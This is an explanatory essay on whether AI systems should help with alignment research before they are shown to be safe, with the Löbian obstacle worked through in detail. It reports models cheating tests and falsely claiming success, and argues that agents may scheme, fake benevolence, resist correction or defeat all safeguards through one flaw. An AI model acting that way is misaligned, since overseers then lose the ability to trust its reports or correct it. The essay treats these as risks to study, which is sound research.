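# Whether AI should help solve alignment before it has been proved safe

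## The question and its terms

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence reliably pursue what its developers, or people in general, intend. Nobody has solved it for systems much more capable than people. No accepted theory would let an engineer show, before switching such a system on, that its goals are good for people and will stay that way. Meanwhile, AI systems have become able to do a fair amount of research, including research on alignment. A developer may therefore have to decide whether to have a capable AI work on the missing theory when nobody can show that the AI itself is safe.

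One answer, *theory first*, is that people must settle the theory of alignment before anyone builds a system powerful enough to need it. The other, *help first*, is that AI systems not yet proved safe should help work out how to align stronger ones. Theory first took shape in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky still described its strategy as finding people who could map all the theoretical problems, and the money to fund them. Help first is now the working plan of AI developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper critical of the approach from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI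 far beyond human ability.

### Friendly, aligned and stable

*Friendly AI* is the oldest of the terms. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, taken by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant the definition to cover systems at that threshold and beyond it, perhaps far beyond it, so he ruled out designs that work only because the AI has limited intelligence or holds a false belief. He thought such designs would fail in the long run.

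By the end of the decade, the definition had shifted from how an AI behaves to what it is trying to do. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used "Friendly AI" for AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". They focused on motivations because, they wrote, nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but people may be able to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. In their example, inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not have shown that it would win, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. So when people on the theory-first side ask for a proof, they are usually asking for a proof about aims, and even a perfect one would leave open whether a system with good aims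 would make mistakes.

*Stable under self-modification* means that a system keeps the same goals when it rewrites itself or builds a successor. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained why one might expect this by default. If Gandhi is offered a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people, he will refuse it, because he judges the pill by the values he has now. A utility function scores outcomes, and an agent acts to raise that score. Most utility functions should likewise survive an agent's own review of them. But the argument requires the AI to correctly predict what each change to itself will do, since Gandhi might take the pill if he were wrong about its effect.

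Stability also doesn't depend on whether the goals are good, because an AI with harmful goals would have the same reason to guard them as Gandhi has to guard his.

The present-day word for most of this is *aligned*. In MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, from December 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein reserved it for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. People now use the word more loosely, applying it to ordinary chatbots and often measuring alignment against what the developer intended, without separately testing whether the intention was good. A system that faithfully served a malicious developer would be aligned in this looser sense, but not Friendly by anyone's definition. The difference between the two words matters little for most of the dispute over helpers, meaning AI systems that people use for alignment research.

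Soares and Fallenstein's definition also requires the people judging a system to have a solid theoretical understanding of why confidence in it is warranted. In their view, a system that merely seems to pursue beneficial goals reliably does not justify that confidence.

### Known to be unfriendly, not shown to be friendly, liable to change

Objections to using an "unfriendly" AI for alignment research can rest on any of three different facts about it, and people in the debate often confuse them. This confusion appears in early writing on the subject. In 2001, Yudkowsky called the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films "unFriendly", but when he compared Friendly with unfriendly AI as a matter of policy, he used "non-Friendly-AI" projects, whose builders had simply not taken on the extra work.

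An AI is *known to be unfriendly* when people have good evidence that its goals are bad. The clearest case today would be a model caught *scheming*, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

An AI is *not shown to be friendly* when the evidence does not settle whether it is friendly. The term describes what people know about the system, whose goals may in fact be good. Every advanced AI system now in use is at best not shown to be friendly, if "shown" means what Soares and Fallenstein meant by it. Good behaviour alone may not be enough to show that a system is friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful, so many designs would look safe at first.

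An AI is *liable to change its goals* when nothing ensures that its current goals will survive its next revision. An AI can have this problem even if it is friendly now and people have shown that it is.

Current models are known to misbehave in particular ways, but they are not known to have bad goals. The most common fault is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for two models of 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Neither result counts as scheming under the definition Bowkis and colleagues use, which allows for isolated misbehaviour of this kind. Because "misaligned"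 can refer either to faults like these or to a hidden aim, it helps to ask which one a speaker means.

The distinctions affect what anyone could do about the problem. More evidence might show that a system in the "not shown" condition is safe or that it is unsafe, but evidence does not fix a system already known to have bad goals. A developer can partly address the third condition by freezing a model so that it cannot rewrite itself while it works, but the concern returns when the frozen model helps design the next one.

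### Recursive self-improvement

The worry about AI systems designing their successors is older than the field of alignment. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science, and thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, but declined to guess what design principles they would use.

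In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI improves AI, the improved AI is better at improving AI, and the cycle repeats. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on how fast this would go. Each advance makes the AI a better researcher, which speeds up the cycle, but the easiest improvements run out first, which slows it down. They leaned towards expecting it to be fast, possibly too fast for the people developing safety measures to keep up.

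Descriptions of how it would happen have changed. In the Singularity Institute's writings, the AI repeatedly edits its own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which today would mean training a new model. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also reported that, as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, though people still chose the research directions.

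On either picture, the order of work matters because a mistake in an early system can pass into everything that system builds. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared human beings, as the first intelligences of their kind, to the first molecule that could copy itself. That molecule was important in history because it came first, even though it was not a sophisticated or robust replicator. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large effect on what came after, for similar reasons.

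They also put a number on the demand. During self-modification an AI might need to make a million code changes, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had written of a billion. Neither figure is an estimate of anything, but simple arithmetic shows what they imply. Suppose each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the system's goals. The chance that a million changes all go well is then

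(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

To raise that to 99%, the risk per change has to fall to about one in a hundred million. Testing could hardly show that a risk is that small, which is a large part of why the early writers thought in terms of proof.

There are far fewer steps when each step is a whole model rather than a code change. Bowkis and colleagues describe the current plan as a sequence of agents. Several copies of Agent N, working with human researchers, look for ways to align Agent N+1 and assess whether it is scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the work on Agent N+2. Using each generation to align the next, more capable one is called *bootstrapping*. To take an invented figure, if every handover had a 99% chance of going well, ten in a row would all go well about 90% of the time, again assuming independence. That sounds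 much more manageable than a million code changes, but the plan depends on somebody being able to work out the real number at each step.

The arithmetic also doesn't account for people noticing a bad step and undoing it. If they could, a chain of imperfect steps might be fine, as it has been in most of science. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that an aether carried light, an error that experiments and relativity later corrected. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment allows for this kind of correction, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone caught the error.

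Anthropic left the outcome open. The rare misalignment in today's models might compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Models might instead be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not, or to stop if they cannot find any.

### What people ask for, from what system, on what evidence

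A program that checks one lemma and a superintelligence that writes the theory of alignment would both count as AI helping with alignment. A yes or no to "should AI help?" has to cover both, so it is better to split the question.

The AI might be asked for a proof, an experiment or a whole theory. Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, call a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over whether the work is good.

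Experiments involve both measurable tasks and fuzzier questions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The strongest methods significantly reduced the faults, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the researchers had held back and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had a score to improve because public benchmarks for the faults already existed. No benchmark settles the fuzzier question of whether a better score means a safer model.

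The most extreme request is one that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, in which somebody types in, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" He held that building a machine that could answer would already require solving Friendly AI.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about what to work on. In one test of that judgement, Anthropic asked models for a next step at 129 moments in real research sessions when the human researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human's next move had been strong, models did better only about 20% of the time.

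Advocates use the term *alignment MVP* ("minimum viable product") for an AI beyond this level, one that can do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. Superintelligence is more capable still, and is the system the whole effort is meant to make safe. People who say that "AI" should or should not do alignment research may mean any of these.

**What evidence of safety must come first?** One could ask for none, on the ground that the system is too weak to do harm or that people will check whatever it produces, or one could ask for tests of how it behaves. A stricter requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Bowkis and colleagues use a broader term, *overall safety assessment*, which includes safety cases, risk reports and even one person's considered judgement. In their plan, this assessment has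 to produce a probability that the next agent is not scheming, and that probability must be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the thing turns out to be true. The first helper, Agent 0, also has to be cleared, since they assume that it is not scheming.

The strictest requirement is a proof. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought one might be achievable for an agent's motives, including how it rewrites itself, because computer chips run code almost perfectly deterministically, but they did not claim to have one.

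## The case for settling the theory first

To someone on the theory-first side, asking an unproven AI for the theory of safe AI puts the cart before the horse. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI's answer to "How do we make AI safe?" is useful only if the AI aims at the right answer.
2. Making an AI aim at the right answer is the very problem that people wanted help with.
3. So an AI can give useful help only after people have solved the problem.

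A useful answer is one that developers could safely act on. A wrong theory that looks right would be worse than no theory, because somebody might build a superintelligence based on it. An AI might also aim for something close to the right answer, such as the answer its readers will approve of, and they might never notice the difference.

If both premises hold for every kind of help, then getting AI's help before settling the theory is hopeless. Most published versions of the argument are weaker, and they differ in what they rule out.

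### Machines that only answer questions

Yudkowsky wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* in reply to people who, he said, every now and then proposed building an *Oracle AI*, a superintelligence that would only answer questions. They usually added that it wouldn't need goals, so nobody would have to make it friendly.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine needs goals to decide how to think. To answer a hard question, it has to choose what to find out, which methods to try and which words to print. If it also improves its own code, it has to choose between possible changes. He thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but their answer depended on having bought a watch and having learned, as an infant, to turn their head.

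When a machine searches hard for answers, the result depends heavily on what it counts as success. Yudkowsky imagined an AI filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that are quick and easy to answer. He also considered a rule that the AI must affect the world only through its answers, with an infinite penalty for breaking it. No computer could obey this rule, because even a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on things outside the room, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option would carry the infinite penalty, so the rule would give the AI no way to choose between them.

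Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take a full general intelligence. By analogy, Yudkowsky called a machine "FAI-complete" (for Friendly AI) if it could output the code for an AI that always does the right thing. Anyone with such a machine could run that code and have a Friendly AI, so building the machine can't be easier than building a Friendly AI. He wrote that plans to have the AI do the hard part tend to run into the same problem again, hidden in "Step 2".

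This is a good argument about the machine, but its builders don't have to know everything it will work out. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did need an exact definition of winning, which the rules of chess gave them. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good answer to Yudkowsky's question, so the real obstacle seems to be defining what the machine should look for.

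Yudkowsky did not rule out building an oracle, but in the discussion under the essay he wrote that its proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still need all the theory and proofs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the idea might be important, so every year or so Yudkowsky reconsidered how much safety it would add.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

People on the theory-first side agree that a superintelligence would presumably know what people mean by "safe", perhaps better than they do. They argue that it could work out exactly what its developers intended and still pursue something else. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives human beings as an example. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to reproduction, but people who have learned this have not decided that contraceptives are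 abhorrent.

In the early picture, programmers write a modest first system, or *seed*, which improves itself until it is a superintelligence. The superintelligence could explain how they should have written the seed, but they need to know that before the seed starts improving itself.

To get round this, the programmers might tell the seed to adopt the correct theory of friendliness once it is clever enough to find it, but they would still have to specify what counts as the correct theory in terms the seed could act on, using signs of friendliness they chose before they had the theory. If those signs were slightly wrong, the grown system would competently pursue the wrong goal. It would also have no reason to correct the mistake, just as Gandhi would have no reason to take a pill that made him want to kill people.

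So the only job people can't delegate is building the first AI system that can safely be given work. Once they have built it, they can delegate a great deal.

Part of this reasoning is outdated. It assumed that programmers would have to define an instruction's meaning in code, and that an early system might be too simple to understand it. Today's language models learn a working understanding of ordinary requests from training, without anyone having to write a theory of meaning first. But understanding a request is still different from caring about it. Soares argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that convincing answers to moral questions mostly show that a model can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveal little about what it pursues.

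### Research that people have to do themselves

In a section of MIRI's research agenda called "Research that Cannot be Delegated", Soares and Fallenstein begin by conceding that smarter-than-human systems might do much of the work on the way to superintelligence. People would not have to solve every part of the problem in advance, provided they could trust the early systems' research. Soares and Fallenstein therefore argue that human researchers should concentrate on what they need to build a minimal reliable system.

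Soares and Fallenstein's main example of work that humans should do themselves was *corrigibility*, an agent's cooperation with its programmers when they correct its design. They thought mistakes in the first version were inevitable, and they expected an agent to resist correction by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including resources that people are using, so most goals would put the agent at odds with people and give it a reason to deceive them. An agent with that incentive is a bad choice to work on corrigibility, which would remove the incentive.

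They contrasted this with computer vision. An agent with almost any goal would benefit from seeing better, so it would have a reason to do vision research well. This suggests a rough test for any piece of research. If an AI with bad goals would still gain from doing it well, the AI's goals matter less.

In a later version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) took a stricter position, writing that people cannot safely delegate *any* AI problem to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to manipulate or deceive them. This seems right, since such an agent might do excellent work on computer vision and still hide something in the code. An AI that merely sees badly, by contrast, could still be a good enough engineer to improve computer vision. On this view, people have to solve the problem of deceptive incentives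 before they delegate anything, and can delegate much more afterwards.

Soares and Fallenstein expected that if programmers penalised deception, the agent would look for ways to resist them that fell outside the technical definition of "deception". They wanted a way of reasoning that never gives the agent an incentive to resist. Their small test case was the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button but has no reason to cause or prevent the press. In 2014 they knew of a partial solution but no satisfactory one, so the part of the theory that had to come first was far from finished.

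Their other reason for not delegating was that, whatever the AI's motives, people may not understand a task well enough to say what it is. Bayesian inference, for example, is the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs when new evidence comes in. An engineer who knows the rule can ask an AI for faster approximations to it and measure how close each one gets. Without probability theory, the engineer could only have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and could not have told whether the result was any good.

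Soares and Fallenstein wanted somebody to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could really play chess, because each step in algebra follows necessarily from the last, but no move in chess does. In 1950, Shannon described an ideal player that works through the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search that entire tree, but a programmer can learn from the description what a practical shortcut is supposed to approximate.

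People who wanted the theory settled first knew that engineers have often built things before explaining them, but they thought this was unacceptable where a mistake could cost lives.

Soares and Fallenstein also considered a compromise much like AI developers' current plans. People could build a system that makes "good enough" decisions, restrict it to areas where they trust those decisions, and have it develop a better theory of decision-making. Soares and Fallenstein replied that what was known in 2014 was not enough even for this. They first wanted to understand the obstacles well enough to justify high confidence that the system would do the job correctly, which is a demanding standard but well short of a complete theory.

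### The proposal of partial safety

Some critics of the Singularity Institute liked the idea of a full theory but doubted it would arrive in time. Other groups were building *heuristic* systems, which use methods that work in practice without a theory of why. The critics wanted safety measures for those systems too, even imperfect ones, such as containment software and ways of spotting dangerous behaviour.

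They put rough numbers on the choice. Suppose the theoretical programme has a 10% chance of success and would give complete safety. Suppose also that the practical programme has a 40% chance of success and would give a 40% chance of safety. The overall chances of a safe outcome are then

0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10 for the theory, and

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for the practical measures.

On these figures the practical measures are the better bet, and nothing stops people from working on both.

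Yudkowsky answered that the 40% estimate came from not looking closely. He had seen many safety ideas that seemed to their inventors to have about a 40% chance of working, and he thought none of them had any chance. He said that someone content with a 40% chance will stop thinking before discovering that the probability of disaster is close to 100%. He denied that he was holding out for perfect safety, but he still worried that small risks would add up over many self-modifications. He advised anyone interested in practical measures to pick one subproblem and solve it thoroughly enough to know they had solved it.

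This is good advice, and people do tend to be vague about the plans they like. But it doesn't show that the practical measures are worthless. An intuitive estimate of zero is no more trustworthy than one of 40%. The critics had already warned that a gut feeling of "99%" should usually be read as about 70%.

They also argued that several weak safeguards might add up. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time. But the failures may not be independent, because an AI much cleverer than the designers might find a single flaw that none of them had thought of and that defeats every safeguard at once. This problem matters a great deal for a superintelligence, but much less for a system no cleverer than the people guarding it.

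Yudkowsky thought an alarm could be useful as an early sign that the developers' whole approach was failing. But he objected to how he expected them to respond, by patching whatever had set it off and then announcing that the AI was back on track.

The case for settling the theory first rested on a belief that nobody can add safety at the end. In his 2013 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky had little hope of giving an arbitrary AI project that was about to destroy the world results that would make its AI safe. The people running it would have to have worked with that concern from the start. His essay *What I Think, If Not Why* gives part of the reason. It describes the default case as an AI built by researchers with shallow insight, which improves itself haphazardly while its values drift. Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to guarantee that its values survive further changes,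 and whatever values it has by then are permanent.

### The same objection to trained networks

Modern developers train a very large network of artificial neurons on data rather than writing an AI's goals in code, and they mostly can't read the workings of the resulting system. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argued that an AI trained this way won't end up caring about what its developers trained it to care about. He expected it to care instead about things that merely correlated with a good score in training.

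His example was food. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a complicated set of tastes rather than a desire for "whatever food is best for passing on my genes". People like ice cream frozen, for instance, but not melted. If he is right, an AI trained to write good alignment research might end up valuing some side effect of writing it. The developers would have trouble detecting this, because the research could look right for a long time.

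Yudkowsky and Soares make the whole case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. On their website for the book, *Resources for Chapter 11* ("An Alchemy, Not a Science") lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions the book answers.

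Their answer in the book, as quoted in the critical response *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, is that an AI able to solve the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They add that a human-level AI could not solve the problem and, if it were honest, would say so. They argue that solving it would take an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before the problem is solved.

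The circular argument is about logic and, if it works at all, applies to an AI of any ability. The book's argument instead depends on the empirical claim that no AI is both capable enough to solve alignment and weak enough to be safe without a solution. Evidence could count against that claim, and much of the modern dispute is about whether useful systems will arrive before dangerous ones.

In the critical response, the author rejects the claim that the AI has to surpass humanity's geniuses, and would settle for agents that people can trust with long pieces of work.

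### Testing the argument

The first premise is false as a claim about every kind of help. Suppose somebody wants the prime factors of a very large number and has a program that prints random numbers. The program has no goal, but if it happened to print the right factors, anyone could confirm them by multiplying them together. Random guessing would take far too long, and a capable AI is useful because it searches so much better. In either case, a reliable check can make up for not knowing what the searcher is after. Likewise, if an AI with terrible goals writes a mathematical proof and a trusted program verifies every line, the theorem is still true.

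A proof that a system has some property helps only if having that property means the system is safe. Someone still has to decide which property that is, and this may be most of the problem. Soares and Fallenstein's example about probability applies here. Once people know exactly what they are asking for, they can often check the answer, but until then they can only read it and see whether it convinces them.

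The argument for settling the theory first is very strong when developers ask an AI for the complete theory of alignment and can judge the result only by how convincing it is. An AI trying to win approval might write a document similar to one from an AI trying to find the truth, or even a better-written one. To act on either document, the developers would have to trust the AI that wrote it, and they wanted the theory because they didn't know how to build an AI they could trust.

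Most real proposals would delegate less to AI. A researcher can give an AI one lemma, one experiment or one search for bugs, and still decide how the pieces fit together. The argument for settling the theory first is much weaker here, because a bad piece does limited damage if people can find it. It gets stronger again if the pieces are hard to check or too numerous for people to review.

The other weak point is the assumption that alignment is a single problem. Getting an AI to give an honest answer to a research question might be much easier than getting a superintelligence to run the world well. If the two are equally hard, using AI to solve alignment is circular. If the first is easier, people could solve it and use the resulting AI to work on the second.

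*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a two-step story of this kind. Developers first create AI agents comparable to emulations of the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then direct those agents to solve the remaining problems. One reader's objection amounts to the old charge about "Step 2", applied here to the first step. The story assumes the answer, the reader argued, since nobody knows how to build an AI that people could trust so widely.

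The objection is partly right. The story leaves out how to make the agents trustworthy, so it isn't yet a plan. But that gap doesn't make it circular. Developers can test a human-level agent, watch it closely, and switch it off and try again if something goes wrong. They can't count on being able to do any of that with a superintelligence, which is a reason to think that making human-level agents trustworthy is easier, even if it is still difficult.

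Nobody has proved that human researchers are friendly or stable. People rely on them anyway, because a single researcher has limited power and colleagues can catch mistakes. The comparison supports using AI systems while they are similarly limited. It doesn't support trusting something far more powerful, and few people would be comfortable giving a human that much unchecked power either.

People who want to settle the theory first argue that delegating alignment research to AI leaves the hardest part to humans. Suppose AI does 90% of the research, and the remaining 10% is specifying what to aim for and how to recognise it. People would have to do that 10% themselves, and nobody could use the other 90% safely without it. If they knew how to do it, they would be most of the way to the theory.

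Some people who want the theory settled first also accept that partial help from AI has value. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, a critic pointed out that the world that has to deal with superintelligence, unlike ours, will already have roughly human-level AIs to work with. A defender of the text agreed that it is important to research *control*, which means getting useful work out of an AI that may have bad goals while preventing it from doing serious harm. The defender also agreed that control is more likely to work if progress is gradual. They still disagreed about whether progress would be slow and careful enough, and the defender was more pessimistic.

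### From finishing the theory in time to stopping development

Yudkowsky originally adopted the theory-first approach as a rule for himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 but did not stop until late 2002, when he saw what those designs would have done if anyone had built them. He concluded that he should not go further until he positively knew it was safe, however clever the arguments for going ahead seemed.

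He also complained that this was embarrassing to admit. People gave credit to researchers who wrote code, or who said they would start as soon as somebody paid them. A researcher who wanted to build general AI but said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status immediately.

One commenter under the essay thought the strategy was risky because anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss something important and finish after somebody else had built a powerful AI. Another reader replied to Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both had a point, since there is no benefit in being first to build an unsafe AI, and a theory that comes too late may not help anyone.

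In 2014, MIRI still hoped to finish the theory before smarter-than-human systems arrived. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that better theory would help whether those systems came in ten years or a hundred, and they thought it wise to start as soon as the problems looked approachable. They admitted that their research might make intelligent systems in general easier to build, but it seemed worth doing because they believed it would make aligned ones drastically easier to build.

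By 2022 that hope had mostly gone. On April 1 of that year, a co-founder of MIRI announced in a post that its new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. The co-founder wrote in the opening line that humanity obviously would not solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

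Soares gave the fuller argument in October 2023. He no longer thought it feasible to solve alignment before the capabilities arrived, unless somebody achieved an uncharacteristically impressive feat of theory. One of his reasons reverses the bargain of 2014. Researchers have to understand an AI to aim it properly, and he now expected them to learn enough to make it more capable before they learned enough to make it safe. This counts against using AI for alignment research, since the AI could help with capabilities sooner, but it also counts against work by human theorists.

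He also doubted that a finished theory would be enough, because people would at some point have to rely on it in conditions they could not reproduce in the laboratory. He compared this to a town that tries out a man called Bob as mock dictator before making him dictator of the whole country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he'll do once he commands the army. Newton's mechanics had also passed a huge number of tests, but it would still fail for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

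Soares concluded that people should "stop entirely" and find some way around the problem, rather than ask for a pause to give alignment researchers more time. MIRI published a new mission and strategy in January 2024, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed in 2025.

In the book they also wrote that they now feel ambivalent about or regret some effects of MIRI's earlier work. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review, lists the funding of DeepMind and the inspiration for OpenAI among those effects and says that the effort "backfired spectacularly". MIRI wanted the theory to come first, but it may have helped to start two of the companies that went ahead without it.

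Yudkowsky's reasoning from 2008 stayed the same through all of this. By then, he held that nobody should build the dangerous system before they had the theory. That meant working on the theory while MIRI expected to finish it, but once MIRI no longer expected to, the same rule meant that nobody should build the system.

Soares's fallback was to turn AI back into a science. Regulators would let a developer increase a system's capabilities only if the developer fully understood the system and could justify the increase. He preferred other routes to a good future, such as *uploading*, which means copying human minds into computers. He thought uploading had its own dangers but that people were more likely to overcome them. Nobody would have proved uploaded minds safe either, but people have long experience of living with minds of that kind.

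## What a proof of stability would have to show

The Singularity Institute wanted a guarantee about an AI's motives and how it rewrites itself, but not about whether its plans would succeed. Yudkowsky and colleagues could accept a failed tactic, because the AI could then update its model of the world and try again. A bad change to the AI's goals is harder to recover from, because it also changes the system that would have to notice the mistake.

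As *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) recounts, in 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design that offered guarantees about self-rewriting. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after a built-in proof searcher proves that the rewrite is worth making. Yudkowsky and colleagues counted Gödel machines among the "theoretical toy systems" that researchers could gradually extend to more realistic conditions.

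Engineers already use formal logic for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots. Soares and Fallenstein gave this as a reason for studying self-improvement in formal logic first. They expected a real AI to reason mostly under uncertainty, and perhaps to reserve something like formal proof for its most dangerous changes to itself.

### Approving a smarter successor

Soares and Fallenstein compared a "smart" drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general would be a different problem, because the general would come up with strategies that nobody expected.

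An AI that builds a smarter successor can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of smarter-than-human agents. The AI therefore has to verify its successor using general facts about how the successor makes decisions, which is called *Vingean reflection*.

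One such fact might be that the successor acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. A parent that follows the same rule can't prove that the successor's actions will be safe by arguing that its own proofs are reliable and the successor's proofs are of the same kind, although this argument looks reasonable.

### The Löbian obstacle

The parent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and whatever the parent knows about the world. The notation □S means "T proves S". Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so □S is a statement of arithmetic, and T can prove statements about its own proofs.

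The successor acts only on proofs in T, so the parent knows that, for any action b:

(1) If the successor does b, then □(b is safe).

The parent wants to conclude:

(2) If the successor does b, then b is safe.

To get from (1) to (2), it needs:

(3) If □(b is safe), then b is safe.

Anyone who relies on T presumably believes (3). But by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves "if □S, then S", then T proves S. A parent that could prove (3) for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including cutting off the power to a hospital, so its approval would be no evidence that an action was safe.

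The proof uses three standard facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- (c) T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. For any S, logicians can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → S", which means "if T proves L, then S". Suppose T proves □S → S.

1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → S).
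2. Using (a) and then (b) twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □S).
3. By (c), T proves □L → □□L. Combined with step 2, this means that T proves □L → □S.
4. T proves □S → S by assumption, so T proves □L → S.
5. L is equivalent to □L → S, so T proves L.
6. By (a), T proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves S.

None of these steps depends on the content of S, so they also work when S is false. If T proves only true statements, it can prove (3) only for actions that it already proves safe. The parent can then approve actions it has checked itself, but it can't approve a smarter successor in general. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is the special case in which S is a contradiction.

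Limits on memory and computing speed don't remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

### How trust runs out

The parent can avoid Löb's theorem by requiring its successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about the world. Let T₁ be T₀ with an extra axiom for every statement S: "if T₀ proves S, then S". Let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extend T₂. An AI that starts in T₃ can then hand over as follows.

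| Generation | Theory it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | One that reasons in T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | One that reasons in T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | One that reasons in T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | None |

The series stops after three handovers. The fourth AI may have much better hardware than the first, but it has no general grounds for approving a fifth.

The designers could start at level 1,000,000 and get a million handovers. But they would have to choose the number in advance, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, even though the AIs are supposed to be improving. The designers could also start with a theory that contains all the finite levels, which would let the first AI choose the number. But it would still have to choose a finite number, and the levels would count down from there.

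A blunter solution is for the programmers to write in an exception that lets the AI build any successor with the same rule and the same exception. If T is sound, every AI in the chain is safe, and the programmers can prove this in a theory stronger than T, so the AI never has to. But the AI has no way to judge a successor with a better logic, or a machine that somebody else built, because neither falls under the exception.

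The obstacle rules out the most natural way for an AI to *know* that its successor is safe, which matters a lot if people want the AI to keep improving its own reasoning after they have stopped checking it. It doesn't show that a stable, self-modifying AI is impossible.

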